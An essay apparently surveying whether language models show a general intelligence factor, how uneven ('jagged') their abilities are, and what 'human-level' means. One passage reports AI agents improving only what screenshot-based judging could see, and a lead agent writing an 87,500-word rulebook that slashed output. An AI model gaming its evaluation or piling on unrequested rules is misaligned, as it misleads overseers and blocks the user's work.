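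Spearman thought there was one underlying cause, which he pictured as a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists proposed fast or efficient nerve cells, or a network linking the frontal and parietal lobes of the brain. Sets of tests that different researchers put together independently yield general factors that correlate above 0.95 with one another, which supports the idea of a single cause. The general factor also predicts how well people do at school and at work.

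The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a positive manifold does not require a common cause. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent processes, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will have about 25 processes in common, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. This is very close to the average correlation in real data, although no process in the example is more general than any other.

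Another explanation, proposed by Han van der Maas and colleagues in 2006, is that abilities help each other grow during childhood. A child with a slightly better vocabulary finds reading easier, so she reads more and learns more words. Her reading also helps her remember new facts, because she has more to connect them to, and makes problems in other subjects more familiar. Abilities that started out unrelated can therefore be correlated by the time children are tested.

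Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Their account resembles Thomson's, but the overlap is concentrated in a small set of processes that control attention and keep track of a goal. Almost every hard test requires these processes. Someone who loses track of the question will get it wrong whether it is about words or shapes, so weak attention lowers all their scores, and a large vocabulary can't make up for it.

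All of these accounts predict positive correlations, so we cannot choose between them from the correlations alone. If one capacity produced every human ability, a machine that acquired that capacity would gain all those abilities. If the correlations come from overlapping processes or from how people develop, they depend on how people are built and raised, and a machine built in another way may not have them, just as a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than people but has no vocabulary.

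### Savants

A few people have abilities almost as uneven as a machine's. Savants have one outstanding skill and a serious disability, very often autism. Some can give the day of the week for any date over several centuries. Others can draw a city in detail after seeing it briefly, or play a long piece of music after hearing it once.

In *The Mind of a Savant* (1995), the linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli described their study of Christopher, a man who could read, translate or hold a conversation in more than fifteen languages and picked up new ones very easily. He scored far below average on most non-verbal tests and lived in sheltered housing because he could not look after himself. The amnesic patient H.M., by contrast, had an above-average IQ but could store almost no new facts.

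Savants are too rare to have much effect on the correlations in a large sample, so they are consistent with the positive manifold. But they refute the stronger claim that a mind needs high general ability before it can excel at anything. They also make some versions of the single-cause theory harder to believe, because whatever Christopher lacked was not necessary for learning Greek.

### Language models as test-takers

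Researchers can analyse language models in the same way, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ilić and Gignac's study uses scores from March 2024, so it doesn't cover newer models. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Every correlation between the twelve tests was positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. The average correlation was 0.73 and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, both well above the human figures.

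The researchers expected four broad abilities below the general factor: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. That model did not fit the data and produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a general factor and one narrower factor, combining reading and knowledge, did fit after some adjustments for tests that were nearly duplicates.

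The tests were probably too similar for a fair comparison with people. Nine of the twelve came from one collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the three scores for specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, as if they were one test. None of the twelve measured short-term memory, visual processing or speed. Ilić and Gignac also point out that models don't get tired and can answer thousands of questions, which makes their scores less noisy and the correlations higher. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

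Later studies with other tests also found a general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues confirmed one across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible factor structures, using answers from more than 4,000 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. The researchers preferred a general factor that affects every question, plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. A single factor predicted answers held back from the analysis less accurately, and six unrelated factors reproduced the correlations less closely. The most flexible structure matched the correlations best but predicted held-back answers poorly, a sign that it had fitted chance patterns in the data.

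Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on the leaderboard are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few originals. Four thousand models therefore provide less evidence than the number suggests, and treating them as independent overstates how well the results represent models in general.

### Size as a common cause

For models, unlike people, researchers know at least one thing that raises nearly every score. A larger network trained on more text usually does better on most tests. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of weights in a model correlated at 0.54 with the model's score on the general factor, and most of the gain came below about 10 billion weights.

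Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that earlier factor analyses mostly picked up model size. He used another set of scores from the same leaderboard and removed the effect of size first. To do this, he fitted a curve that predicts each test score from the number of weights, then kept only how far each model was above or below the curve. A small model that does well for its size gets a positive value, even if its score is low.

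*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports Kearns's results before and after correcting for size. Before the correction, a single factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, the variance that the tests share. The correction lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about what psychologists find in people. Size therefore explains some of the positive manifold in models, but a substantial part remains.

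The remainder could also reflect something other than a general ability, such as the quality of training data. Most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, so one who cleans that text better than others can improve a model's history, law and reading comprehension together. Similarly, rich countries tend to have better roads, hospitals and schools than poor ones because they have more money to spend on all three. But roads and hospitals are still different things, and building one doesn't produce the other.

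### Later models are better at everything

Combining models from different years can produce a general factor even when the abilities tested are unrelated. Suppose one model from 2023 scores 20 on coding and 30 on translation, and another scores 30 on coding and 20 on translation. Two models from 2026 show the same pattern, with one scoring 70 on coding and 80 on translation, and the other 80 on coding and 70 on translation. Within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at translation, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models it is 0.92, because the newer ones are better at both.

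Krakauer tested for this using the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and code. He used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for the largest share of their total variance. This first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to predict scores on each benchmark from the models' release dates, and repeated the analysis on the differences from those lines. The first component still accounted for 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were still positive.

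Zhu did the same on much newer data, from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. The sample had 421 configurations, each a model at one setting of how much it reasons. The main results are based on the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%.

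The size of this drop is very uncertain because there are so few models. When Zhu repeatedly resampled the data, the results ranged from a 5-point rise in the share to a 33-point fall. The size of the drop also depends on the choice of sample. With only one configuration for each of 89 models, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points.

Adjusting for date may also remove too much. If AI companies had built a real general ability and improved it every year, that ability would correlate closely with date, and the adjustment would remove much of it. The adjusted figures show how models of the same age differ, which is useful for choosing between them, but they can't show how much of the progress from year to year has a single cause.

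### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer also divided his models by period and analysed four benchmarks in each: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

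He reads this as a rise and fall. In 2023 most companies followed the same recipe of larger networks and more text, so their models differed mainly in how far they had taken it. From late 2024 some models wrote out long chains of reasoning, which helped more with competition mathematics than with general knowledge, and the scores began to diverge.

The explanation is plausible, but four models are far too few to test it. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 in a sample of four, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.7 to almost 1. Even with eight models, it runs from about 0.2 to 0.96. Krakauer says that the last period is only descriptive, and the 64% is weak evidence about the models of 2026. In Zhu's newer and larger sample, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance.

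Krakauer goes further and argues that models are specialising underneath the general factor, so that a gain in one skill comes with a loss in another. His evidence is that, after he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. The method alone would produce most of this negative correlation. If all five benchmarks load about equally on the first component, removing it amounts to subtracting each model's average. The remaining values must then add up to zero for every model, so any result above the average has to be balanced by others below it. Five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

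The correlations that stayed positive after the subtraction are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53). This looks like two broad abilities, one for hard reasoning and one for carrying out procedures, although data from 19 models is weak evidence for either.

### Why the number of factors varies

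Some researchers have found several factors. In the earliest study that Kearns reviews, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models in 2023 and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The fit was well below the usual standard, as they expected with so few models. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Aviya Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

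These results conflict less than they seem to, because the number of factors depends on the rule for when to stop adding factors. Kaiser's rule, a common one, keeps every component with a size above 1, where 1 is the variance of a single test. In the earlier example with two word tests and two shape tests, the components have sizes of 2.4, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the rule keeps two. If the correlation between word tests and shape tests rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the sizes become 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and the rule keeps only one, even though the word tests and shape tests still form separate clusters.

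Parallel analysis is a stricter rule. The analyst generates random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keeps a component only if it is larger than nearly all of the corresponding random ones. In Zhu's data, the second component had a size of 0.91, while random scores could produce one of 1.57, so parallel analysis kept one factor, as Kaiser's rule did. A third criterion, under which a factor is kept if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra loadings, gave four factors from the same 96 rows.

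The percentages also can't be ranked against each other to find out how general models have become. Ilić and Gignac's 66% and Krakauer's 92% are shares of the total variance, while Zhu's 74.5% and Kearns's 72% are shares of the common variance only. A share of the common variance depends on how many factors the analyst extracts. With one factor it is always 100%, so Zhu extracted three to have something to compare.

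### Predicting a score from the other scores

Zhu's second test avoids the counting problem. If models differ in only one way, a single overall score should predict a model's score on a missing benchmark as accurately as a more detailed description of the model does. The test leaves out one benchmark, describes each model by its results on the other eleven, and predicts the missing score for models not used in the fitting. The main targets were four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, command-line tasks, banking procedures and customer service.

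A plain average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in these scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement is small but larger than chance would easily produce, and it also appeared on seven of the eight other benchmarks. Models therefore seem to differ in more than one way, though one number accounts for most of the difference.

This result came from linear learners, which predict a score from a weighted sum of the inputs. With tree learners, which sort models into groups by whether an input is above some threshold, the three factors did worse than the plain average on all four economic benchmarks. I give the linear result more weight because the tree learners were less accurate in general and 96 rows is little data for them. Still, the three factors' advantage is modest and depends on the choice of method.

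The first factor holds 74.5% of the common variance, but on its own it accounted for only 11% of the variation, far less than the plain average did. The calculation can also produce a slightly different first factor on a different computer system, because the data do not determine its direction very precisely. A large share of the common variance is therefore not enough to show that an analysis has isolated a capacity such as general ability.

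### A perfect correlation with an uneven profile

Even if one factor explained every difference between models, their abilities could still be very uneven by human standards. The following three models have perfectly correlated scores.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 15 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 25 |
| Typical person | 70 | 70 |

Each gain of 20 points on task A goes with a gain of 10 on task B, so the correlation is exactly 1 and a general factor accounts for all the variance. But Model 3 is 10 points above the typical person on task A and 45 points below on task B. If the pattern continued, a model with a perfect 100 on task A would score only 35 on task B.

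Factor analysis cannot detect this gap, because it begins by rescaling the scores on each task to the same average and spread. Adding 45 points to each model's score on task B would bring Model 3 up to human level on both tasks, but the analysis would give the same result. Conversely, if three models score 70 and 72, 71 and 71, and 72 and 70 on the two tasks, the correlation between the tasks is −1, although every model is at or above human level on both and scores almost equally on the two.

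A general factor across models is evidence that a model that scores higher than other models on one benchmark will probably do so on most benchmarks. Models could still reach human level on different benchmarks at different times, because the timing depends on each ability's starting level and rate of progress, which correlations don't measure.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores for what is supposedly one ability differed widely between two versions of a test. They used Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid reasoning in which people complete a grid of patterns. People get about 81% right when the patterns are pictures, but nine people averaged only 43 to 44% on a version the researchers made from letters and symbols. Models, by contrast, did better with text than with pictures. GPT-5, for example, got 54% of the text puzzles right when it had to choose an answer and 60.5% when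 it wrote its own. The two versions used different puzzles and the human sample was tiny, but a person and a model with the same score on one version could score very differently on the other.

A weakness that all models share, such as the zero that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored for long-term storage, is even harder to detect with factor analysis. A column of zeros has no variance and can't correlate with anything, so the analyst has to delete it before starting.

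## Uneven ability profiles: how they are measured and what causes them

Factor analysis removes the human level from the data, so researchers have to compare a model with people one ability at a time to see where it is ahead and where it is behind. This comparison produces an ability profile, and researchers call a model jagged when its profile has peaks and valleys that a typical human profile lacks.

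### From a jagged frontier to jagged intelligence

The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven colleagues about an experiment with management consultants. According to the summary in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The frontier separates tasks AI can do from tasks it can't, and it is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a consultant can lie on opposite sides of it.

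According to O'Toole (2026) in *Phrase*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted in July 2024 that he had come up with the term "jagged intelligence" for models that solve complex mathematical problems but fail at very easy ones. A leading model had just told him that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before.

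The observation is older than the word. Moravec had noticed in the 1980s that computers found adult tests easy and a one-year-old's skills hard.

### Jagged compared with whom

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) point out that jaggedness only makes sense relative to people. Human abilities are uneven too. Most people can recognise hundreds of faces but can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, and a model with the same pattern would count as smooth. The researchers use a group of people rather than one person as the baseline because nobody is equally good at everything, and a savant such as Christopher would be a very odd standard.

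If a language model were the baseline, people's abilities would look jagged. People would be much worse than the model at finding eight items in a million tokens of text, and much better at remembering next week what they learned today. Jaggedness is therefore a mismatch between two ability profiles, and a jagged model can be better or worse than a person overall.

The machine that Kurzweil forecast would be jagged in this sense, since only its pattern recognition would be at the human level.

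### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues first ask which abilities the profile should list. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, is short and draws on decades of psychology. But it may leave out skills that people lack, and nobody has shown that a model's score on "reasoning" predicts how useful it is at work. Practical skills such as coding or writing are easier for users to interpret, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them. A list of the tasks for which people actually use AI would interest policymakers most, but it would keep changing and always be out of date.

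The next step is to put every score on a human scale. For each task, subtracting the human average from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation gives the model's z-score. A z-score of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average. Morris and colleagues cap z-scores at 3 and −3 so that one extreme result, such as multiplying a billion times faster than people, doesn't outweigh the rest of the profile.

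The example uses two Gemini models and two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is Chollet's set of grid puzzles.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
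| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores. An index of 0 would mean the model was either equally far above people on every task or equally far below them. With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two z-scores, which gives 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model's profile is more even because it improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

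Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method, and two tasks cover only a small part of a profile. The baselines also come from different groups, since students must do well in an earlier contest to sit the AIME, while the ARC average comes from a broader group. If the baseline were ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, raising their indices to about 2.0 and 1.3.

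The index can also fall because a test lacks questions hard enough for the strongest models. A model with full marks on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47. It would get that index even if it were much better at mathematics than at puzzles, because neither test could measure the difference.

A high index does not imply a weakness either. Suppose Kurzweil's machine had z-scores of 3 for recall, calculation and speed and 0 for pattern recognition. Its index would be 1.30, not much below Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although it would be at or above the human average in all four. Checking whether a machine falls short anywhere requires looking at its lowest scores.

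### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what such a profile should contain. Its framework, also from Google DeepMind, has eight basic faculties and two that combine them.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions |
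| Attention | Focusing on what matters for the task |
| Learning | Gaining new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Keeping information over time, and discarding what is out of date |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back impulses and switching approach |
| Problem solving (combined) | Finding solutions in particular fields |
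| Social cognition (combined) | Interpreting other people and responding suitably |

The list of faculties leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks, though Burnell and colleagues want testers to record it for every faculty. Pattern recognition also has no entry of its own. It would come under at least perception, learning and problem solving, much as it did in the older psychological scheme.

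The comparison group is a sample of adults who represent the population and have finished secondary school. They do the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. The machine's score on a faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues would consider a score below the median on any faculty a significant weakness. A machine above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

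The median test is harder than it sounds, because most people would fail it. If the faculties correlate at 0.5 with one another, roughly the average for human mental tests, only about one person in eleven is above the median on all ten.

Tools also make abilities harder to measure. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any tools its developer built in, because developers rarely disclose enough for anyone to separate the model from its tools. But when a system looks up a historical date on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They suggest deciding separately for each test whether to allow tools.

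The framework has no results yet. Burnell and colleagues' three profiles are of hypothetical systems, and they consider existing benchmarks inadequate, with large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public contest to design tests for five of the faculties. The work of Hendrycks and colleagues is still the best source for a measured profile on ten abilities. The newest model they tested is GPT-5.

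### Rewards where a program can check the answer

Training on problems that a program can mark gives a model a huge number of reliable, easily produced corrections in mathematics and coding, but hardly any in judging whether a poem is good.

Suppose a model writes two poems, one better than the other, and 60% of readers prefer the better one. It takes about 65 readers for the majority to pick the better poem 95% of the time. The proof assistant Lean can check a proof in a single run. Training on poems would therefore take far more effort per correction than training on proofs, and the corrections would reflect the tastes of the readers the developer had hired.

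Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* separates "objective" intelligence, which handles problems with verifiable solutions, from "subjective" intelligence, which handles questions such as how to live a good life, and claims that only the objective kind can be trained. It adds that psychologists keep finding a general factor because all their tests measure objective intelligence. The point about tests is fair, since an ability that nobody tests cannot show up in the correlations between test scores.

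The claim about training is too strong. People can rank answers that no program can check, and developers have long trained models on such rankings. There is also little direct evidence for the milder claim that checkable rewards make profiles more uneven. Morris and colleagues suggest only that this sort of training may increase jaggedness. Krakauer's data fit the milder claim, because performance in mathematics and general knowledge began to diverge when companies adopted this training, but his last period contained only four models. A good test would be to train two copies of one model, only one of them with checkable rewards, and compare their profiles.

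### The 15 puzzle

Researchers understand much better how the contents of the training data can produce a gap, because they can build a model and choose everything it learns from. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, did this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they run from 1 to 15.

Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 tokens: the 15 tiles, the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 tokens describe the starting board. Each later token names the tile that slides into the empty square, until a full stop marks the puzzle as solved. He made a million random starting boards, had a conventional program solve them, and trained a small network of the type used in ChatGPT only to predict the next token of these sentences.

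The trained network solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards. It made exactly the same moves as the conventional program on 2,996, solved two with different moves and failed on two. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave it a board one move from the solution. For example, if tiles 1 to 14 are in place and only tile 15 has to slide across, the right answer is "15" and a full stop. The network made several unnecessary moves and then tried to move a tile that could not move. It did the same with a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence did not indicate that they were wrong.

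The cause is that random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards quite possibly included none. Every one of the million solutions did pass through a board one move from the end, but always after a long list of moves. The network evidently hadn't learned that the same position calls for the same move when it comes at the start.

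A person learns the puzzle in the opposite order, and anyone who can solve a scrambled board can solve an almost finished one. Mixing easy boards into the training data would presumably close the gap, just as adding an example of a benign mole beside a ruler corrected the toy classifier. But someone has to know about the gap first, and a test of 3,000 random boards has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any board within 20 moves of the solution.

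Large language models learn from far more varied text, so their gaps are harder to trace. Karpathy's example may be a similar case, because 9.11 comes after 9.9 in software versions and numbered headings, and both are common online.

### Text as the main medium

A language model receives text as tokens. Burnell and colleagues call this conversion flawed and lossy, and blame it for models' trouble with spelling and with small changes in wording. If "strawberry" arrives as one or two tokens, the model can't look at the letters and count them as a child would, so it has to have learned the word's spelling from other text. This weakness has a specific cause and is little evidence of how well the model reasons.

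Models are also stronger in some media than others. A model given a long contract as text doesn't have to find the words on a page. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave pattern puzzles to people and models, people did better with pictures and models did better with text. Robotics is a low point, because there is no collection of touch data comparable to the internet for robots to learn from.

### What developers choose to build

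Some low scores, such as the zero that GPT-4 and GPT-5 received for long-term storage, result from a design decision. Others exist because companies put their effort elsewhere. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, notes that AI developers have focused on code and video.

Benchmarks influence these choices because developers can see their progress on them and advertise it. In the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest, for example, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, and the best scored 24%, according to Chollet and colleagues. The entries had to be cheap to run, and commercial models were already doing better, but a year later GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. An ability with a well-known test and a prize is likely to improve faster than one without them, such as metacognition.

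These causes overlap, so how much each one contributes is unknown. Mathematics, for instance, has checkable answers, plenty of text and famous contests, and it is written in symbols.

### Average quality and the task in hand

Users need to know whether a model will get the present task right, but they usually know only how good it is on average. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, compares the model's knowledge to a bridge on pylons. The pylons are tasks it can do reliably, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. If spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone whose limit is 6 metres would think the bridge safe from the engineer's figure, but should not cross it.

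In the full model, the pylons are scattered at random along a line, with an average of λ per unit of length. The average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ, because long gaps take up more of the line. For a task at distances a and b from the pylons on either side, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b). This is 4 × 4/8 = 2 in the middle of the 8-metre span and 0.5 in the middle of the 2-metre span. The average over all tasks is 1/(3λ), so a user who can't tell where the pylons are should rely on the model only if she can tolerate an expected squared error that large.

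Doubling the number of pylons in the simple bridge gives spans of 1 and 4 metres. The longer spans still make up 80% of the distance, so the bridge is as uneven as before in relative terms. Gans thinks this helps explain why models keep surprising people even as their benchmark scores rise. But every span is now below the 6-metre limit, so the unevenness no longer matters in practice for this user, who can cross safely anywhere.

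The result also depends on developers adding knowledge without regard to where the gaps are. If they instead put one new pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span, the average span underfoot drops to 3.6 metres, almost as low as the 3.4 metres from doubling the number of pylons everywhere. Gans calls this kind of improvement regularity, and it requires developers to find the long spans. Users gain in a similar way if they can see the pylons, because they can then use the model for the safe tasks and do the others themselves.

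In a follow-up paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) applies the idea to organisations that choose a system by its benchmark score. If a system gets 98% of letters and 70% of contracts right, it scores 84% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. A law firm whose work is 90% contracts and 10% letters would get about 73%. Gans therefore recommends that providers publish scores by type of task, so that buyers can weight them to match their own work.

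METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete at a given level of reliability. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability but only about 15 minutes at 80%. On the curve METR fits, halving the length of a task roughly doubled that model's odds of success. If the curve held for very short tasks, the model would have been 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds or less.

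Horizons also differ by domain. In July 2025 METR estimated that they were about 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software and reasoning problems, though they were growing at a similar rate. Gans's model would predict a constant ratio between two growing horizons.

These figures are more than a year old. *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?*, a Faster, Please! article written when Claude Fable 5 came out in 2026, cites a report in The Economist that the latest models could finish jobs that would take a human engineer more than a working day, up from under an hour at the start of 2025. This growth is impressive, but it is in engineering, one of the models' strongest areas.

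### Mollick's tests of Claude Fable 5.2

In April 2025 Mollick called OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 a form of "Jagged AGI". He described them as superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that it often took an expert to tell which were which (quoted in Willison, 2025). In November 2026 he used the same label for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but wrote in One Useful Thing that the jaggedness was no longer about simple errors or hallucinations.

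Mollick had asked Fable to do several long projects outside film-making and ordinary programming. On its first attempt, it turned a small keyboard into a game console with six games, apparently without any published instructions. Asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and designed a service that uses the agendas of 201 local governments to tell equipment sellers about public works before they go out to tender. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had submitted the plan. He stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

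The weaknesses were in judgement. Fable rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked it himself and with other AI systems. But the first version was dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable's research paper on company registration fees had a clever design and, on a first reading, was better than Mollick would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable answered each criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

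新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same tests, describes a large group of Fable agents that had built 328 animated 3D worlds of mixed quality. Three teams had independently made a whirlwind of animals. Mollick told the agents to stop building and polish what they had. They decided to accept a new version only if other agents judged it better than the old one on 12 screenshots. Teams began to improve only what the screenshots showed, so the lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules. Twelve days later the rulebook had 204 sections and 87,500 words, enough to fill about an eighth of a million-token context window, and output had dropped from hundreds of worlds a day to about a dozen. Mollick had asked a second group of agents to review the process, and they brought output back above 30 worlds a day.

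Fable assigned critics or fact-checkers to nearly every project. They found faults and added fixes, but none checked whether the work as a whole had become too long or too dull, so Mollick had to do that himself. He accepts part of the blame because "polish" was a vague instruction, and he notes that people build bureaucracies too.

Mollick's account is one person's description of a model he used before its release, with no scoring and no comparison group. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds the demonstrations convincing but could not afford to repeat them. Mollick's definition of AGI also leaves out physical work and dealing with people, which may be among the areas where AI is weakest.

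### Whether profiles are becoming smoother

Many well-known gaps have closed. In Sana Labs' interview *Ethan Mollick*, the interviewer recalled that models were good enough to win gold at the mathematics Olympiad before OpenAI could say that ChatGPT correctly counted the letters in "strawberry". Mollick agreed that the frontier keeps changing. *Infinite midwit* claims that the hole in the middle of AI's abilities is as big as it was in 2022, but offers no measurement.

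The few measurements over time conflict. The index that Morris and colleagues calculated fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between two generations of Gemini, so by that measure profiles are getting smoother. In the scores by Hendrycks and colleagues, the profile became more uneven. Storage was at zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the average of the other nine abilities rose from 3 points out of 10 to 6.3, so the gap between storage and the rest more than doubled. Morris and colleagues had picked a weakness that developers were already working to fix, while the storage weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues included persisted because of how the models were designed.

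Both comparisons end in 2025. For 2026 there are only scores on separate tests, which mostly show models improving in the weak areas that have benchmarks. These scores tend to exaggerate how even models' abilities have become, because they leave out weaknesses that no benchmark measures.

Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that it may be limited to one stage of development, and that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever abilities it lacked. To do so, it would first have to detect what it lacked. Fable did not detect that its course was dull or that its rulebook had become an obstacle, and the commercial models that Golsefid tested in the same year seldom detected that a problem was impossible. This kind of detection is part of metacognition, one of the faculties for which Burnell and colleagues found too few tests.

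## What "human-level" means for a machine with uneven abilities

A program might translate contracts better than most professionals but be unable to phone a client and ask what a clause means. Whether it is a human-level translator depends on four choices: which tasks count, which people it has to match, how much it may cost, and how to combine the results into one verdict. The same choices arise for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system with roughly human breadth of ability.

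AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, gives examples of how these choices can change whether a machine counts as human-level. A few customers will always prefer human waiters, so a standard that requires machines to replace people in every job is too strict to be useful. Machines that gave slightly worse but much cheaper haircuts could replace all hairdressers without matching their skill. A machine that could do everything a person can but cost ten billion dollars a year to run would take almost nobody's job, yet it would matter a great deal to anyone worried about what it might do.

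There is also no agreement on which people a machine should be compared with. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a post on GreaterWrong, recommends dropping the term. One commenter had always taken it to mean the median person, while another counted anything from the 10th percentile up to the best human performance. A chess program that beats only a fifth of players is human-level by the second definition but not by the first. According to the post, no human would have human-level intelligence if the term meant matching the best person in every field.

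### Why the first "human-level" machine might be far above people

People usually use "human-level AI" to mean a machine that is at least as good as a person at every relevant skill. AI Impacts points out that such a machine would in practice be much better than a person at many of those skills. Suppose people score 100 on every skill, and a machine scores 10,000 at arithmetic, 300 at translation and 60 at planning a wedding. By this definition, the machine is not human-level until its wedding planning score reaches 100. If its other scores haven't dropped by then, it will be far better than people at arithmetic and translation.

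Kurzweil's combination argument has almost the same conclusion but stronger premises. He had to assume that pattern recognition was the one major ability machines lacked (premise 2), whereas AI Impacts assumes only that the machine's abilities are uneven, with any number of gaps. Premise 4, that machines keep their old strengths, still affects how far the machine would surpass people. There also has to be room to improve on human performance, and some skills leave very little. For example, adults almost never mistake a cup for a spoon, so no machine can be much better at telling them apart.

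AI Impacts can use weaker premises because most of its conclusion follows from the strict definition. Its argument describes what a machine will be like when it qualifies as human-level, but not when that will happen or which ability will come last. Under this definition, a machine could be superhuman at most things for decades without qualifying.

Under a looser standard, a machine is human-level if it is "competitive with a human", with some superhuman talents and some missing skills. AI Impacts says people rarely use this standard, probably because it is hard to define meaningfully. A microscope could count as superhuman by this standard, since a company may be willing to pay more for it than for a worker, even though it has no agency or general reasoning ability and nobody expects it to shape the future.

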